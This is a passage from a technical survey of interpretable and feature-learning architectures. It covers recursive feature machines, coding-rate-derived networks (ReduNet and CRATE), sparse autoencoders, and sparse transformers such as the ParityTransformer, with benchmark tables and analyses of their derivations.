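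The last condition rules out the product of three hidden inputs, the earlier example of a function that fixed kernels cannot learn efficiently. That product also has no part of degree 1 or 2 for the first fit to find. Boix-Adsera and colleagues still found that recursive feature machines learned it with 50 inputs and 5,000 examples, and that the correct three inputs stood out in M. In this setting, the lower bound for fixed kernels implies a mean squared error of at least 0.74, compared with 1 for always predicting 0. The bound does not apply to recursive feature machines because their kernel depends on the labels. A 2025 paper by some of the researchers behind the multi-index proof studies a closely related algorithm on functions of a few inputs.

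### Corrupted data and adversarial changes

In *K-Inverse-RFM*, Pasternak (2025) compared recursive feature machines with neural networks on modular arithmetic and other mathematical tasks. The kernels did significantly worse than the networks when some training labels were wrong, when some kinds of examples were much more common than others, and when the numbers were encoded in a more complicated way. Transforming the training labels closed some or all of the gap, depending on the task, and sometimes put the kernels ahead. The thesis covers only mathematical problems, so it doesn't show how large the gap is on noisy real-world data.

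Kernels do better than neural networks with standard training against adversarial changes, which are small changes to an input that an attacker chooses to cause a mistake. Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, attacked kernel machines and neural networks on several image and tabular datasets. As they allowed larger changes, the kernels lost accuracy more slowly than the networks with standard training. The difference reached 40 percentage points in some tasks with many classes and 70 points in some with two, even though accuracy on unchanged inputs was nearly the same. On some datasets, the kernels were about as robust as networks trained specifically to resist such attacks.

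Recursive feature machines kept nearly all of this robustness, but additional rounds of feature learning sometimes reduced it. A plausible reason is that when M stretches a direction tenfold, it also makes an attacker's change in that direction ten times as large. Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data*, propose a variant that encourages the prediction at each training point to change only along the direction of that point. They report that it is more robust than the original on tabular data.

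### Reading the learned matrix

The diagonal of M shows how sensitive predictions are to each input, and the top eigenvectors show which inputs act together. If an eigenvector has a positive entry for one input and a negative entry for another, raising the first changes the prediction in the same direction as lowering the second.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues used the diagonal to check a network that detected lipstick in photographs of faces with 90.8% accuracy. Both M and the first layer's weights were concentrated on the eyes. When the researchers replaced the lips in every test photograph with those of one person, accuracy fell by only 3.7 points. When they replaced the eyes instead, it fell by 27.2 points, to just above chance. The network had learned to detect lipstick largely from the eyes, because people who wear it often wear eye make-up or otherwise differ around the eyes.

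Each diagonal entry is an average of squares, so it does not show whether an input raises or lowers the prediction. When xRFM predicts house prices in California, for example, longitude has the largest entry, but a reader needs to know the state's geography to guess that houses near the coast cost more. The entries also depend on the units of the inputs, so Beaglehole and colleagues standardise every column first. They leave a comparison with established measures of feature importance, such as Shapley values, to future work. Even a correct matrix describes only which inputs the model uses, and the function the kernel computes from them is as hard to interpret as in ordinary kernel regression.

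### Concept directions in language models

The same algorithm can analyse the internal representations of a language model. Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, collected prompts with and without a concept, such as a false statement, and recorded the model's hidden representation of the last word fragment at every layer. They fitted a recursive feature machine to each layer and used the top eigenvectors of M as directions for the concept. A final classifier combined the results from the layers. For some concepts, 64 labelled prompts were enough.

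With Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from 2024, this method detected false answers in one benchmark with 93.8% accuracy. Replacing the recursive feature machines with logistic regression gave 93.5%, so most of the information was available to a linear method. Recursive feature machines had a larger advantage on another benchmark, with 68.4% accuracy against 61.4%.

Adding a multiple of a concept's direction to the model's hidden representations during generation also steered the output toward that concept, such as a particular programming language or Shakespearean English. Adding two directions at once combined the concepts in the output.

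## Networks derived from an explicit objective: ReduNet and CRATE

ReduNet and CRATE start from a formula that scores the representation itself, whereas the main test of a representation in the methods so far was how well it predicts labels. Each layer of ReduNet and CRATE is a step toward a higher score.

### The coding rate

The formula comes from data compression. In 2007, as *On the Limits of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction for Out-of-Distribution Generalisation* (2026) recounts, Yi Ma and colleagues sorted data into groups by looking for the grouping that takes the fewest bits to store. The coding rate estimates how many bits per vector it takes to store a set of vectors with a typical error of ε. For N vectors with d entries each, written as the columns of a matrix Z, it is

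R(Z) = ½ log₂ det( I + (d/(Nε²)) ZZᵀ )

The determinant is a product of one factor per direction, and each factor grows with the vectors' energy in that direction. Vectors on a single line therefore take less space to store than vectors that spread in many directions. The formula assumes Gaussian data. For other data, *PRISM* (2026) describes it as a geometric stand-in for the volume the vectors fill.

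In 2020 Yaodong Yu, Yi Ma and colleagues turned the coding rate into a goal for representation learning, the principle of maximal coding rate reduction:

ΔR = R(Z) − Σⱼ (Nⱼ/N) R(Zⱼ)

Here Zⱼ contains the Nⱼ vectors of class j. The score is high if all the vectors together spread widely and the vectors of each class occupy few directions. Suppose there are four vectors of length 1, two from class A and two from class B, and ε² = ½.

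| Arrangement | All vectors | Average over classes | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four at (1, 0) | 1.16 | 1.16 | 0 |
| Each class has one at (1, 0) and one at (0, 1) | 1.58 | 1.58 | 0 |
| Class A at (1, 0), class B at (0, 1) | 1.58 | 1.16 | 0.42 |

Only the last arrangement scores above zero. The vectors need a fixed length, because otherwise a network could raise the score just by making them longer. Unlike the Fisher ratio, the score can be positive even when all the classes have the same mean.

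### ReduNet: layers without backpropagation

Chan, Yu and You (2021), in *ReduNet*, build a network by climbing this score with gradient steps and making each step a layer. With α = d/(Nε²) and αⱼ = d/(Nⱼε²), the step for the features of class j is

Zⱼ ← Zⱼ + η(E − Cⱼ)Zⱼ, then rescale every vector to length 1

E = α(I + αZZᵀ)⁻¹ and Cⱼ = α(I + αⱼZⱼZⱼᵀ)⁻¹

where η is the step size. The matrix E is large in directions that few features use, so adding EZⱼ spreads the features out. Cⱼ is large in directions that class j rarely uses, so subtracting CⱼZⱼ flattens the class.

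For example, suppose both vectors of class A point at 30° and both vectors of class B at 60°, with ε² = ½ and η = 1. The first layer turns them to 22° and 68°. The angle between the classes grows from 30° to 46°, then to 61° and 71° in the next two layers. Over these three layers, the rate reduction rises from 0.13 to 0.25, 0.34 and 0.39, approaching its maximum of 0.42.

The label of a new input is unknown, so the layer has to estimate which Cⱼ to apply. It computes Cⱼz for every class and gives more weight to classes for which this vector is short, since Cⱼz is short if z lies in directions that class j uses. This weighting makes the layer nonlinear.

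The training features determine E and every Cⱼ by formula, so one pass through the data builds the whole network. If shifting an image must not change its class, the training set has to include all shifted copies, which makes E and every Cⱼ act as convolutions. Backpropagation can refine the network but isn't necessary.

There is little evidence that this construction works. *Deep Networks from the Principle of Rate Reduction* (2020), which introduced it, describes its experiments as preliminary and limited to basic datasets. The matrix inverses also require a lot of computation, and the CRATE researchers say they make the method hard to use at large scale.

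### Compressing tokens with attention

CRATE applies the same idea to the transformer, the design behind most current language and vision models. A transformer turns its input into a set of vectors called tokens. A vision transformer (ViT) with 16-pixel patches, for example, turns an image of 224 × 224 pixels into 196 tokens. Each layer has two parts:

- **Self-attention** lets tokens exchange information. Three learned matrices turn each token into a query, a key and a value. The inner products of a token's query with all keys pass through the softmax function, which converts them into positive weights that add up to 1. The token then receives the average of the values with these weights. Several "heads" do this in parallel with different matrices.
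- **A multilayer perceptron (MLP)**, a small two-layer network, processes each token separately.

Yu, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction*, look for an objective that would make both parts reasonable. For the tokens Z of a single image, they maximise

R(Z) − Σₖ R(UₖᵀZ) − λ‖Z‖₀

The columns of each Uₖ are p perpendicular unit vectors that span a subspace, and ‖Z‖₀ counts the nonzero entries. The second term uses K subspaces in place of ReduNet's classes, so the objective needs no labels. Optimizing it encourages tokens to be spread out overall, compact within each subspace and sparse.

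The first part of a CRATE layer lowers the second term by gradient descent. Let γ = p/(Nε²), and let Gₖ = (UₖᵀZ)ᵀ(UₖᵀZ) be the table of inner products between tokens after projection onto subspace k. The exact gradient is

γ Σₖ UₖUₖᵀZ (I + γGₖ)⁻¹

Yu and colleagues simplify it in four steps:

1. They replace the inverse with I − γGₖ, the start of its series expansion. This is accurate only if the eigenvalues of γGₖ are well below 1.
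2. They replace Gₖ with softmax(Gₖ), so that each token interacts mainly with similar tokens.
3. They replace Σₖ UₖUₖᵀZ with Z, which is exact if the subspaces are perpendicular and together fill the space. With step size κ, the update is then (1 − κγ)Z + κγ² Σₖ UₖUₖᵀZ softmax(Gₖ).
4. In the final architecture, they set the factor in front of Z to 1.

The result is self-attention in which one matrix, Uₖᵀ, produces the query, the key and the value.

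Denoising also leads to a similar operation. If a single token lies on one of the K subspaces and carries a little noise, the best estimate of the clean token is approximately a weighted sum of its projections onto the subspaces. The softmax weights favour the subspace in which the projection is longest. This softmax weights subspaces, whereas the one in attention weights tokens, so the two derivations agree only in part.

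### Sparsifying them with a threshold

The remaining two terms call for tokens that are spread out and sparse. Yu and colleagues assume that each token is a sparse combination of the columns of a square, nearly orthogonal dictionary D. Multiplying by such a matrix hardly changes the coding rate, so the first term drops out and an ordinary sparse coding problem is left. If Y denotes the tokens after attention, one ISTA step that starts from Y itself gives

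Z = ρ( Y + ηDᵀ(Y − DY) − ηλ )

where ρ is the rectifier. This step replaces the MLP. If D is exactly orthogonal and η = 1, it reduces to ρ(DᵀY − λ), a rotation followed by a threshold.

Yu and colleagues concede that this argument is heuristic. Their appendix gives a stricter argument, which leads to a slightly simpler step that rescales the tokens and applies a threshold. The stricter argument assumes that all tokens are perpendicular to one another, even though the preceding attention step makes similar tokens more alike. They expect the assumption to hold at the start of training, when the subspaces are random.

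### What the derivation leaves to training

In ReduNet, formulas determine all the matrices. In CRATE, the derivation supplies the order of the operations, the shared matrix for queries, keys and values, and the threshold. Backpropagation on class labels then fits the contents of these operations:

- the subspaces Uₖ and the dictionary D, separately for each layer;
- an extra output matrix W, which takes the place of Uₖ when the heads' results return to the token;
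- the parts CRATE shares with other transformers, such as the patch encoder, the normalisation and the classifier.

Yu and colleagues describe the subspaces and the dictionary as a model, estimated from the data during training, of the tokens that enter each layer. The subspaces differ between layers, so each layer works on a slightly different objective. The matrix W has no counterpart in the derivation. In *An In-depth Investigation of Sparse Rate Reduction in Transformer-like Models*, Hu, Zou and Xu (2024) trained a version without W on CIFAR-10 and obtained 76.9% accuracy, compared with 86.7% for the standard CRATE.

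### Accuracy on ImageNet

The first table compares networks that Yu and colleagues trained on ImageNet's 1.2 million images with vision transformers of similar size.

| Model | Parameters | ImageNet top-1 |
|---|---|---|
| CRATE-Tiny | 6.1 million | 66.7% |
| ViT-Tiny | 5.7 million | 71.5% |
| CRATE-Base | 22.8 million | 70.8% |
| ViT-Small | 22.1 million | 72.4% |
| CRATE-Large | 77.6 million | 71.3% |

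The gap shrinks from 4.8 points to 1.6 as the networks grow, but making CRATE-Base 3.4 times larger adds only half a point of accuracy. CRATE-Base is about as accurate as the learned scattering network of Zarka, Guth and Mallat (70.3% with 31.2 million parameters), and both are well below ViT-5's 86.0%.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling White-Box Transformers for Vision*, traced the problem to the sparse coding step, whose dictionary has only an eighth as many parameters as a transformer's MLP. Their version, CRATE-α, changes this step in three ways. They tested each change on a Base model with 32-pixel patches, trained first on ImageNet-21K (about 14 million images) and then on ImageNet.

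| Version | ImageNet top-1 |
|---|---|
| Original CRATE | 68.5% |
| Dictionary with four times as many atoms, and two ISTA steps | 73.8% |
| Separate dictionary for converting the code back into a token | 75.8% |
| Adding the result to the token instead of replacing it | 76.5% |

Yang and colleagues maintain that the model remains mathematically interpretable. This claim is most convincing for the first change, which brings the largest gain. The layer now computes a code A in an overcomplete dictionary D, starting from zero as ISTA normally does, and passes on the reconstruction DA. However, the code is now sparse instead of the token, while the objective rewards sparse tokens.

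The other two changes weaken the derivation. With a second dictionary D̂, the output D̂A no longer approximates the token. The addition also makes sense only if D̂ differs from D, since adding a good reconstruction to a token would merely double it. With one ISTA step instead of two, the whole block would be

Y + D̂ρ(ηDᵀY − ηλ)

which is an ordinary transformer MLP with a rectifier. Only the second step sets CRATE-α's block apart.

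CRATE-α is much more accurate than CRATE. The next table shows models that trained on ImageNet-21K before ImageNet.

| Model | Parameters | ImageNet top-1 |
|---|---|---|
| CRATE-α-Base, 16-pixel patches | 72 million | 81.2% |
| ViT-Base, 16-pixel patches | 87 million | 84.0% |
| CRATE-α-Base, 8-pixel patches | about 72 million | 83.2% |
| CRATE-α-Large, 16-pixel patches | about 254 million | 84.6% |
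| ViT-Large, 16-pixel patches | about 304 million | 85.2% |
| CRATE-α-Large, 8-pixel patches | about 254 million | 85.1% |

The two Large models with 16-pixel patches received images of similar size and needed similar amounts of computation. The study that reported the ViT-Base figure used larger images for the final training, which may explain part of ViT-Base's 2.8-point lead. The Base models differ by 14.2 million parameters, equal to two 768 × 768 matrices in each of 12 layers, because CRATE uses one matrix for queries, keys and values. This saving does not make the network faster, since CRATE-α-Base needs 25.8 billion operations per 224 × 224-pixel image and ViT-Base needs 17.6 billion.

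Yang and colleagues also trained a Huge model with 527 million parameters on image-caption pairs. Without training on ImageNet labels, it classified ImageNet images with 72.3% accuracy, 2.5 points higher than the Large model. A standard vision transformer of the same class did better.

### Language models

Yang and colleagues also trained CRATE-α to predict the next token in a text, using OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability a model assigns to the correct token. The last column shows this loss converted into a typical probability.

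| Model | Parameters | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRATE-Base | 60 million | 3.37 | 3.4% |
| CRATE-α-Small | 57 million | 3.28 | 3.8% |
| CRATE-α-Base | 120 million | 3.14 | 4.3% |
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 2.85 | 5.8% |

GPT-2 is OpenAI's 2019 language model. The comparison understates CRATE-α's performance, because limited resources forced the researchers to stop training the Small model after 80% of the planned steps and the Base model after 55%. The original CRATE completed all 600,000 steps and still performed worse than a smaller CRATE-α. A text model must not use later tokens to predict earlier ones, but the original derivation doesn't account for this constraint. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning*, a textbook co-written by several of CRATE's developers, added a derivation of a causal version in 2026.

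### Does each layer lower the objective?

If the derivation describes what the trained network does, each layer should improve the objective. Yu and colleagues tested this on 1,000 ImageNet images. In the trained CRATE-Small, the coding rate within the subspaces and the share of nonzero entries both usually fell from layer to layer. The main exception was the last layer, where the share of nonzero entries rose. Both measures were much worse in an untrained network and improved during training. The learned subspaces were nearly perpendicular, as the derivation assumes.

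Hu and colleagues found a mistake in CRATE's attention step. The coding rate is a logarithm, and its series expansion has a first-order term that shrinks the tokens and a second-order term that partly offsets the shrinking. CRATE sets the factor in front of the token matrix Z to 1, which discards the first-order term and leaves only the second-order term.

| Update | New z | Coding rate (bits) |
|---|---|---|
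| None | 0.5 | 0.161 |
| Exact gradient step | 0.1 | 0.007 |
| Inverse replaced by two terms | 0.125 | 0.011 |
| First-order term also dropped | 0.625 | 0.238 |
| Softmax also added, as in CRATE | 1.0 | 0.500 |

The first two updates compress the token, and the last two expand it. Hu and colleagues saw the same effect in a stack of 12 attention layers with random subspaces and 196 random tokens. Every layer raised the coding rate, which it should have lowered.

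With more tokens, the attention step also pulls similar tokens together. For two tokens of length 1 at an angle of 30°, in one subspace that covers the plane, the CRATE step reduces the angle to 16° but nearly doubles their length, so the coding rate rises from 0.85 to 1.64 bits. Rescaling the tokens to length 1 afterwards lowers the rate to 0.81 bits. CRATE's normalisation layers limit the growth in length, but the attention step by itself is not a descent step on the stated objective.

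Hu and colleagues next measured the complete objective, with the sign reversed so that lower is better, in full CRATE networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Before training, it fell over the first nine of the 12 layers and then rose, which partly supports the design. They suspect that the rectifier in the sparse coding step does some of the compressing. But during training, the measure rose at nearly every layer. They suggest that an untrained network compresses too much and that training restores information needed for classification.

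This seems to contradict Yu and colleagues, who found that training improves the terms. The two groups used different datasets, and Yu and colleagues left out the first term, the overall spread of the tokens. Both findings could be correct if training reduced the first term by more than it reduced the other two, but neither group tested this.

Reversing the sign of the attention step should correct the mistake. The table shows the results of this and other variants on the two datasets.

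| Variant | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention step as derived, without W | 76.9% | 43.4% |
| Same, with the sign reversed | 81.5% | 55.1% |
| Output matrix transposed, original sign | 85.5% | 60.6% |
| Standard CRATE, with W | 86.7% | 62.4% |

Correcting the sign improves accuracy by 4.6 and 11.7 points. But transposing the output matrix improves it more, even though the derivation gives no justification for doing so. Accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether a layer carries out its intended optimisation step.

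The objective may still help predict how well a trained network generalizes. Hu and colleagues tested how well it and 22 other measures predicted the gap between training and validation loss among trained networks of the same width. The objective had the highest rank correlation, 0.445, slightly ahead of the classification margin at 0.415. Adding it to the training loss raised CIFAR-10 accuracy by 0.7 percentage points for the weakest variant and by 0.1 for the standard CRATE.

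### Are the parts easier to read?

A longer paper on CRATE, also titled *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction* (2023), claims that CRATE's internal representations are "much more interpretable" than those of standard transformers. One way to test this is to check whether the representations separate objects from their background. The MaskCut algorithm groups an image's patches by the similarity of their representations, without using labels, and the resulting outlines can be compared with outlines drawn by people.

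Yang and colleagues ran this test on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, with Base networks trained only to classify. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average precision of the outlines was 0.4 for ViT, 1.0 for CRATE and 1.1 for CRATE-α. The Large CRATE-α reached 1.4. All these scores are very low. In their examples, ViT missed the main object in most images and CRATE-α found it. Standard vision transformers trained without labels can also develop representations that outline objects, so the property isn't specific to networks derived from an objective.

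The test also shows only that similar tokens belong to the same object. That result fits the idea of compression toward subspaces, but it does not show what any particular subspace or atom stands for, so the test does not measure what the derivation was meant to provide.

### Faster attention

Ordinary attention compares every pair of tokens, so its computation grows with the square of their number. In December 2024, Ziyang Wu and colleagues introduced the Token Statistics Transformer, which avoids these comparisons by using a different form of the coding rate objective. *Towards Interpretable and Efficient Attention* (Wen, Huang and Li, 2025) gives a simplified version, in which the network sums the squares of each coordinate over all tokens and shrinks the coordinate by a smaller fraction when the sum is larger. Tokens influence one another only through these sums. With ε = 1 and a step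 size of 1, a coordinate whose squares add up to 9 loses 10% of its value, and one whose squares add up to 1 loses 50%.

Wen and colleagues propose a compromise in which attention first forms a small number of representatives, each a weighted average of the tokens. It compresses them with a CRATE-style attention step, then uses the same averaging weights to pass the change back to all tokens. They compared the mechanisms in otherwise identical small networks trained on ImageNet.

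| Attention | Token comparisons | ImageNet top-1 |
|---|---|---|
| CRATE | 2.8 million | 72.1% |
| Representatives | 1.1 million | 71.4% |
| Representatives, without the compression step | 1.0 million | 71.8% |
| Token Statistics Transformer | 0.9 million | 68.5% |

The third row fits the theory poorly. Compressing the representatives is the step that comes from the objective, yet removing it raised accuracy by 0.4 points, and by 0.6 points in a smaller pair of networks.

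Like CRATE, these networks use a freely trained output matrix, which Wen and colleagues say "compromises the theoretical rigour" but is crucial for accuracy. They also let training choose the sign of each step, so a layer can expand the tokens instead of compressing them. The later half of the layers consistently compressed the tokens in nearly all their models, but early layers often expanded them, and the researchers cannot yet explain why. One benefit did follow from the theory. A subspace moves little when its basis vectors change slightly, so small random changes to the attention weights barely affected a network that labels every pixel of an image, while a standard transformer failed under the same changes.

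### Attention without a sparse coding step

In *Attention-Only White-Box Transformer via LeJEPA-Based Self-Supervised Pretraining*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) move the first term of the CRATE objective, which spreads the tokens out, from the layers into the training loss. LeJEPA, a method for training without labels, pushes the distribution of representations toward a Gaussian with equal variance in all directions. Bai and colleagues prove that, for a fixed total variance, the coding rate is also highest when the variance is equal in all directions. The two goals differ, since LeJEPA also constrains the shape of the distribution.

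Each layer then handles only compression and sparsity. Using a standard optimisation method called ADMM, it keeps two copies of the tokens, compresses one with attention, applies a threshold to the other, and uses a third set of numbers to pull the copies together. The threshold solves its part of the problem exactly, so the layer needs no dictionary. The attention step also keeps the first-order term that CRATE drops.

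They trained this network and CRATE with LeJEPA, then fitted a linear classifier to the frozen representations. The table includes an earlier attention-only network that Peng Wang and colleagues derived from denoising.

| Model | Parameters | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRATE-Base | 21.4 million | 89.2% | 63.6% |
| Network of Bai and colleagues | 14.4 million | 88.9% | 63.5% |
| Earlier attention-only network | 14.4 million | 84.2% | 57.5% |

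The new network has a third fewer parameters than CRATE and is almost as accurate. After training on ImageNet without labels and fine-tuning all layers on CIFAR-10, it reached 95.3%, compared with 96.0% for CRATE. Bai and colleagues do not report ImageNet accuracy, so it is unclear whether harder tasks need the dictionary. The dictionary may matter there, since a larger one added 5.3 points in CRATE-α.

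*PRISM* uses the coding rate to derive a transformer that separates signal and noise into perpendicular subspaces, and *Structured Token Statistics Transformer* (2026) derives linear-time attention from tighter bounds on the rate.

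## Language models built with sparse dictionaries

Recursive feature machines can find a direction in a language model for a concept that a researcher has already chosen. Sparse dictionaries can also find concepts nobody was looking for, because fitting them requires no labels. Researchers either fit a dictionary to the activations of a trained network or build sparsity into the network before training.

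CRATE's language models fell short of GPT-2. Its sparse coding step was derived from an objective, whereas the three designs below modify a standard transformer so that people can interpret its parts. They are still deep networks trained by backpropagation, and no theorem explains what they learn.

### Sparse autoencoders and their error

A single neuron in a language model often responds to many unrelated things. The superposition hypothesis attributes this to the network representing more features than it has dimensions. Under this hypothesis, each feature has its own direction in activation space and only a few features are active at once, so the activations for one token are a sparse combination of these directions. Dictionary learning assumes signals of this kind.

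A sparse autoencoder estimates these directions. From the activations x of one layer, it computes

z = f(Ex + b), x̂ = Dz + c

where E and D are learned matrices, b and c are learned constants, and f sets most entries to zero. For f, researchers use a rectifier or a rule called TopK, which keeps only the k largest values. The columns of D are the atoms. In the standard version, training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁ over many tokens. This is the sparse coding objective with a single thresholding step in place of an iterative solution, much like the soft-threshold encoder that Coates and Ng applied to image patches.

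The main weakness of this approach is that x̂ only approximates x, so any explanation in terms of the atoms leaves out what the network does with the difference. Delisle and Tan (2026) show in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that the usual accuracy score hides much of this error. In the middle layers of most models they studied, a few extremely large activations put 70% to 99.9% of the variance along a single direction. Autoencoders reconstruct that direction almost perfectly, so they can score well even if they reconstruct the other directions poorly.

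In Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, about 0.11% of the variance lies outside the main direction. The autoencoder left 33% of that part unexplained, or 0.04% of the total, so its reported score was 99.96%. Across the models tested, autoencoders with 64 active atoms left 12% to 33% of the variance outside the main direction unexplained. Delisle and Tan then removed the main direction before training and added it back afterwards. This cut the remaining error by 34% for Qwen, but by less than 5% for the other models they tested.

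A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct activations well even if its atoms aren't the features the network uses. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real models, four types of autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variance but found mostly the common directions. The TopK version recovered 43% of the true directions, and the other three recovered only 7% to 9%.

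The researchers also trained autoencoders on a real language model while keeping either the atoms or the encoder at or near their random starting values. These autoencoders scored up to 0.87 on an automated test of how well a short description predicts when an atom is active, compared with 0.90 for normally trained ones. As with random patches on CIFAR-10, a high score may depend little on what the dictionary learned.

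### The Sparse Transformer

One way to avoid the reconstruction error is to make the network's own neurons sparse. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, changed only the MLP in each transformer layer:

MLP(x) = V_out TopK(ReLU(V_in x))

For example, with k = 2, TopK turns the values (0.3, 1.2, 0, 0.8) into (0, 1.2, 0, 0.8). The output is a weighted sum of the active neurons' columns in V_out. These columns serve as a dictionary, and the sparse code is exact because the network computes with it.

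The main model has five layers and represents each token by 256 numbers. Each layer has 8,192 MLP neurons, of which at most 8 are active for any token. The training data is TinyStories, a collection of children's stories written by GPT-4.

To measure interpretability, the researchers sampled 100 neurons. GPT-4o-mini described each neuron based on the passages that activated it most strongly. Using only this description, GPT-4o-mini then predicted which of 20 other passages activated the neuron (10 did). The score is the share of correct predictions.

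| Model | MLP neurons per layer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | – | 0.500 |
| Dense, small | 256 | 0.565 |
| Dense, same loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | 0.605 |
| Dense, same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | 0.667 |
| Sparse Transformer | 8,192, with 8 active | 0.866 |

Width alone therefore explains little of the gain. A description can predict when a neuron is active without explaining how the neuron affects the output, so Korznikov and colleagues also looked for circuits, small groups of neurons that produce a particular prediction.

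After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gives "eat" a probability of 98%. The researchers ranked neurons by how much switching them off changed this probability, then added them to the circuit until it could reproduce the prediction. Eleven neurons were enough:

- In the first layer, some neurons respond to the words "for", "something" and "to".
- Others in the first two layers respond to a character's hunger or to names.
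- Neurons in the last three layers pass on information about verbs and raise the probability of "eat".

The model kept about 95% of the original probability when all MLP neurons except these eleven were switched off, and 20% when only these eleven were switched off. Forcing the hunger neuron to a strongly negative value made "eat" much less likely and unrelated verbs such as "spin" more likely.

The same procedure on 15 more prompts gave a median circuit size of 12 neurons, but for one prompt it found no working circuit within the limit of 50 neurons. Some of these circuits are incomplete. For a sentence ending in "mirror", three neurons reproduced the prediction, but switching them off left 91% of the probability intact, so other neurons must be able to produce the same prediction. The circuits also contain only MLP neurons, so they don't explain how attention moves information between words.

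To see what sparsity costs, the researchers trained 35 models with different widths and numbers of active neurons. If M is the number of MLP neurons divided by 256 and K is the number of active ones, the loss approximately follows a power law:

loss ≈ 1.696 · M^(−0.038) · K^(−0.015)

For the main model, with M = 32 and K = 8, the formula gives a loss of 1.44, and the measured loss was 1.47. Cutting K from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3%, and making the MLP 2.3 times as wide cancels the increase. Korznikov and colleagues take this as a sign that larger transformers could be very sparse without losing accuracy. However, the formula is based on one small dataset and one network depth, and at M = 64 and K = 8 almost 23% of the neurons were never or almost never active. A dense network reaches the same loss as the main model with only M = 4, so the sparse model has nearly six times as many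 weights, excluding token embeddings.

Because the model's true atoms are known, it can also be used to test methods for interpreting trained networks. The researchers fitted a sparse autoencoder to the output of the third layer's MLP, using the correct number of atoms and the correct sparsity. The average cosine similarity between a true atom and the closest learned one was only 0.465. A transcoder, which predicts the MLP's output from its input, reached 0.709, so imitating the MLP's computation seems to reveal more about it than compressing its output.

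They also trained a dense MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse one. Each dense neuron drew most of its activity from about 150 sparse neurons, often with unrelated meanings, as the superposition hypothesis predicts.

### The ParityTransformer

The Sparse Transformer stores its whole dictionary as weights, which takes a lot of memory and computation in larger models. Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026) found in *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* that adding a learned dictionary before every MLP would increase a transformer from 1.3 billion to 4.5 billion parameters and cut its training speed to about a third. Their ParityTransformer uses a fixed dictionary and computes each atom as needed.

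The calculation starts from the atom's number in binary. For each coordinate, a fixed table selects some of the binary digits. With d coordinates, the coordinate is +1/√d if these digits contain an even number of ones and −1/√d otherwise. For example, with d = 4, the coordinates might use the first digit, the second digit, the third digit and all three digits. Atom 5 is 101 in binary, which gives (−1, 1, −1, 1)/2. Atom 6 is 110, which gives (−1, −1, 1, 1)/2 and is orthogonal to atom 5.

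The real table comes from the theory of error-correcting codes, a construction that the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 suggested to the researchers. The first d atoms are simply the coordinate directions. Mack and colleagues prove that the coherence of the dictionary is at most

2/√d + 1/d

which is 0.045 for d = 2,048. With 48 active atoms, the number of active atoms times the coherence is at most 2.1, still too high for the theorem on sparse codes, which requires less than 0.5. The proof also concerns only the dictionary, and the rest of the network has to learn how to use it.

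The network chooses the active atoms by searching a hierarchy. In a version with three levels, it scores all 1,024 atoms on the top level and keeps the best 16. Each of these has 256 children on the second level, and the network keeps 32 of all these children. It then scores the children of those 32 on the third level and keeps 64. The search computes at most 13,312 scores, roughly a tenth of the number needed to score every atom. The weighted sum of the chosen atoms then replaces the input to the MLP.

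The MLP receives only the sparse code, so every feature it uses must appear in that code. An autoencoder fitted after training can't guarantee this. Attention still uses dense activations because placing the dictionary there gave less interpretable results in early experiments.

Mack and colleagues trained models with 203 million and 1.3 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens of educational web text. For comparison, they fitted autoencoders to a dense transformer with a similar loss. The results were mixed:

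- In sparse probing, which predicts a concept from a few features, the ParityTransformer scored 0.802 and the two autoencoders 0.786 and 0.769.
- On the automated description test, it scored 0.796, and the autoencoders did better, with 0.859 and 0.891.
- It showed almost no feature absorption, a fault in which a general feature fails to respond because a more specific one has taken over some of its cases.
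- Changing a prediction, such as the pronoun that follows an occupation, took fewer edits to its features than to those of the autoencoders.
- Strengthening features to steer generated text toward a concept gave a best score of about 0.23, against 0.18 for the dense model. The scale runs from 0 to 2, so neither method worked well.

The researchers estimate that a ParityTransformer takes 8 to 14 times as long to train as a dense transformer of similar capability, mostly because it needs more tokens. The larger model needed 20 billion tokens to match the loss that a dense network of the same size reached with 3 billion, and each token took 1.2 times as long. Multiplying the two ratios gives about 8. The same calculation gives about 14 for the smaller model with two levels and about 19 for the version with three levels.

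The smaller model's ratio may be too low, because the researchers stopped its dense competitor partway through a longer training schedule. When they trained the larger dense network this way, it used 6.8 billion tokens, more than twice as many as with a schedule of the right length.

### Weight-sparse transformers

Both of these designs limit how many features are active but leave the connections between them dense. For example, each MLP neuron in the Sparse Transformer has weights to all 256 numbers that represent a token. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, limited the connections instead. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the others to zero. The share of nonzero weights fell gradually during the first half of training, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. The networks,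 which were trained to predict Python code, also keep only a quarter of their activations. Most have eight layers and represent each token by 2,048 numbers.

Gao and colleagues measured interpretability by the size of circuits. They wrote 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, an algorithm searched for a circuit, the smallest set of components that could still do the task with every other component fixed at its average value. A circuit's size is the number of nonzero weights connecting its components. At the same overall loss, circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than in dense ones.

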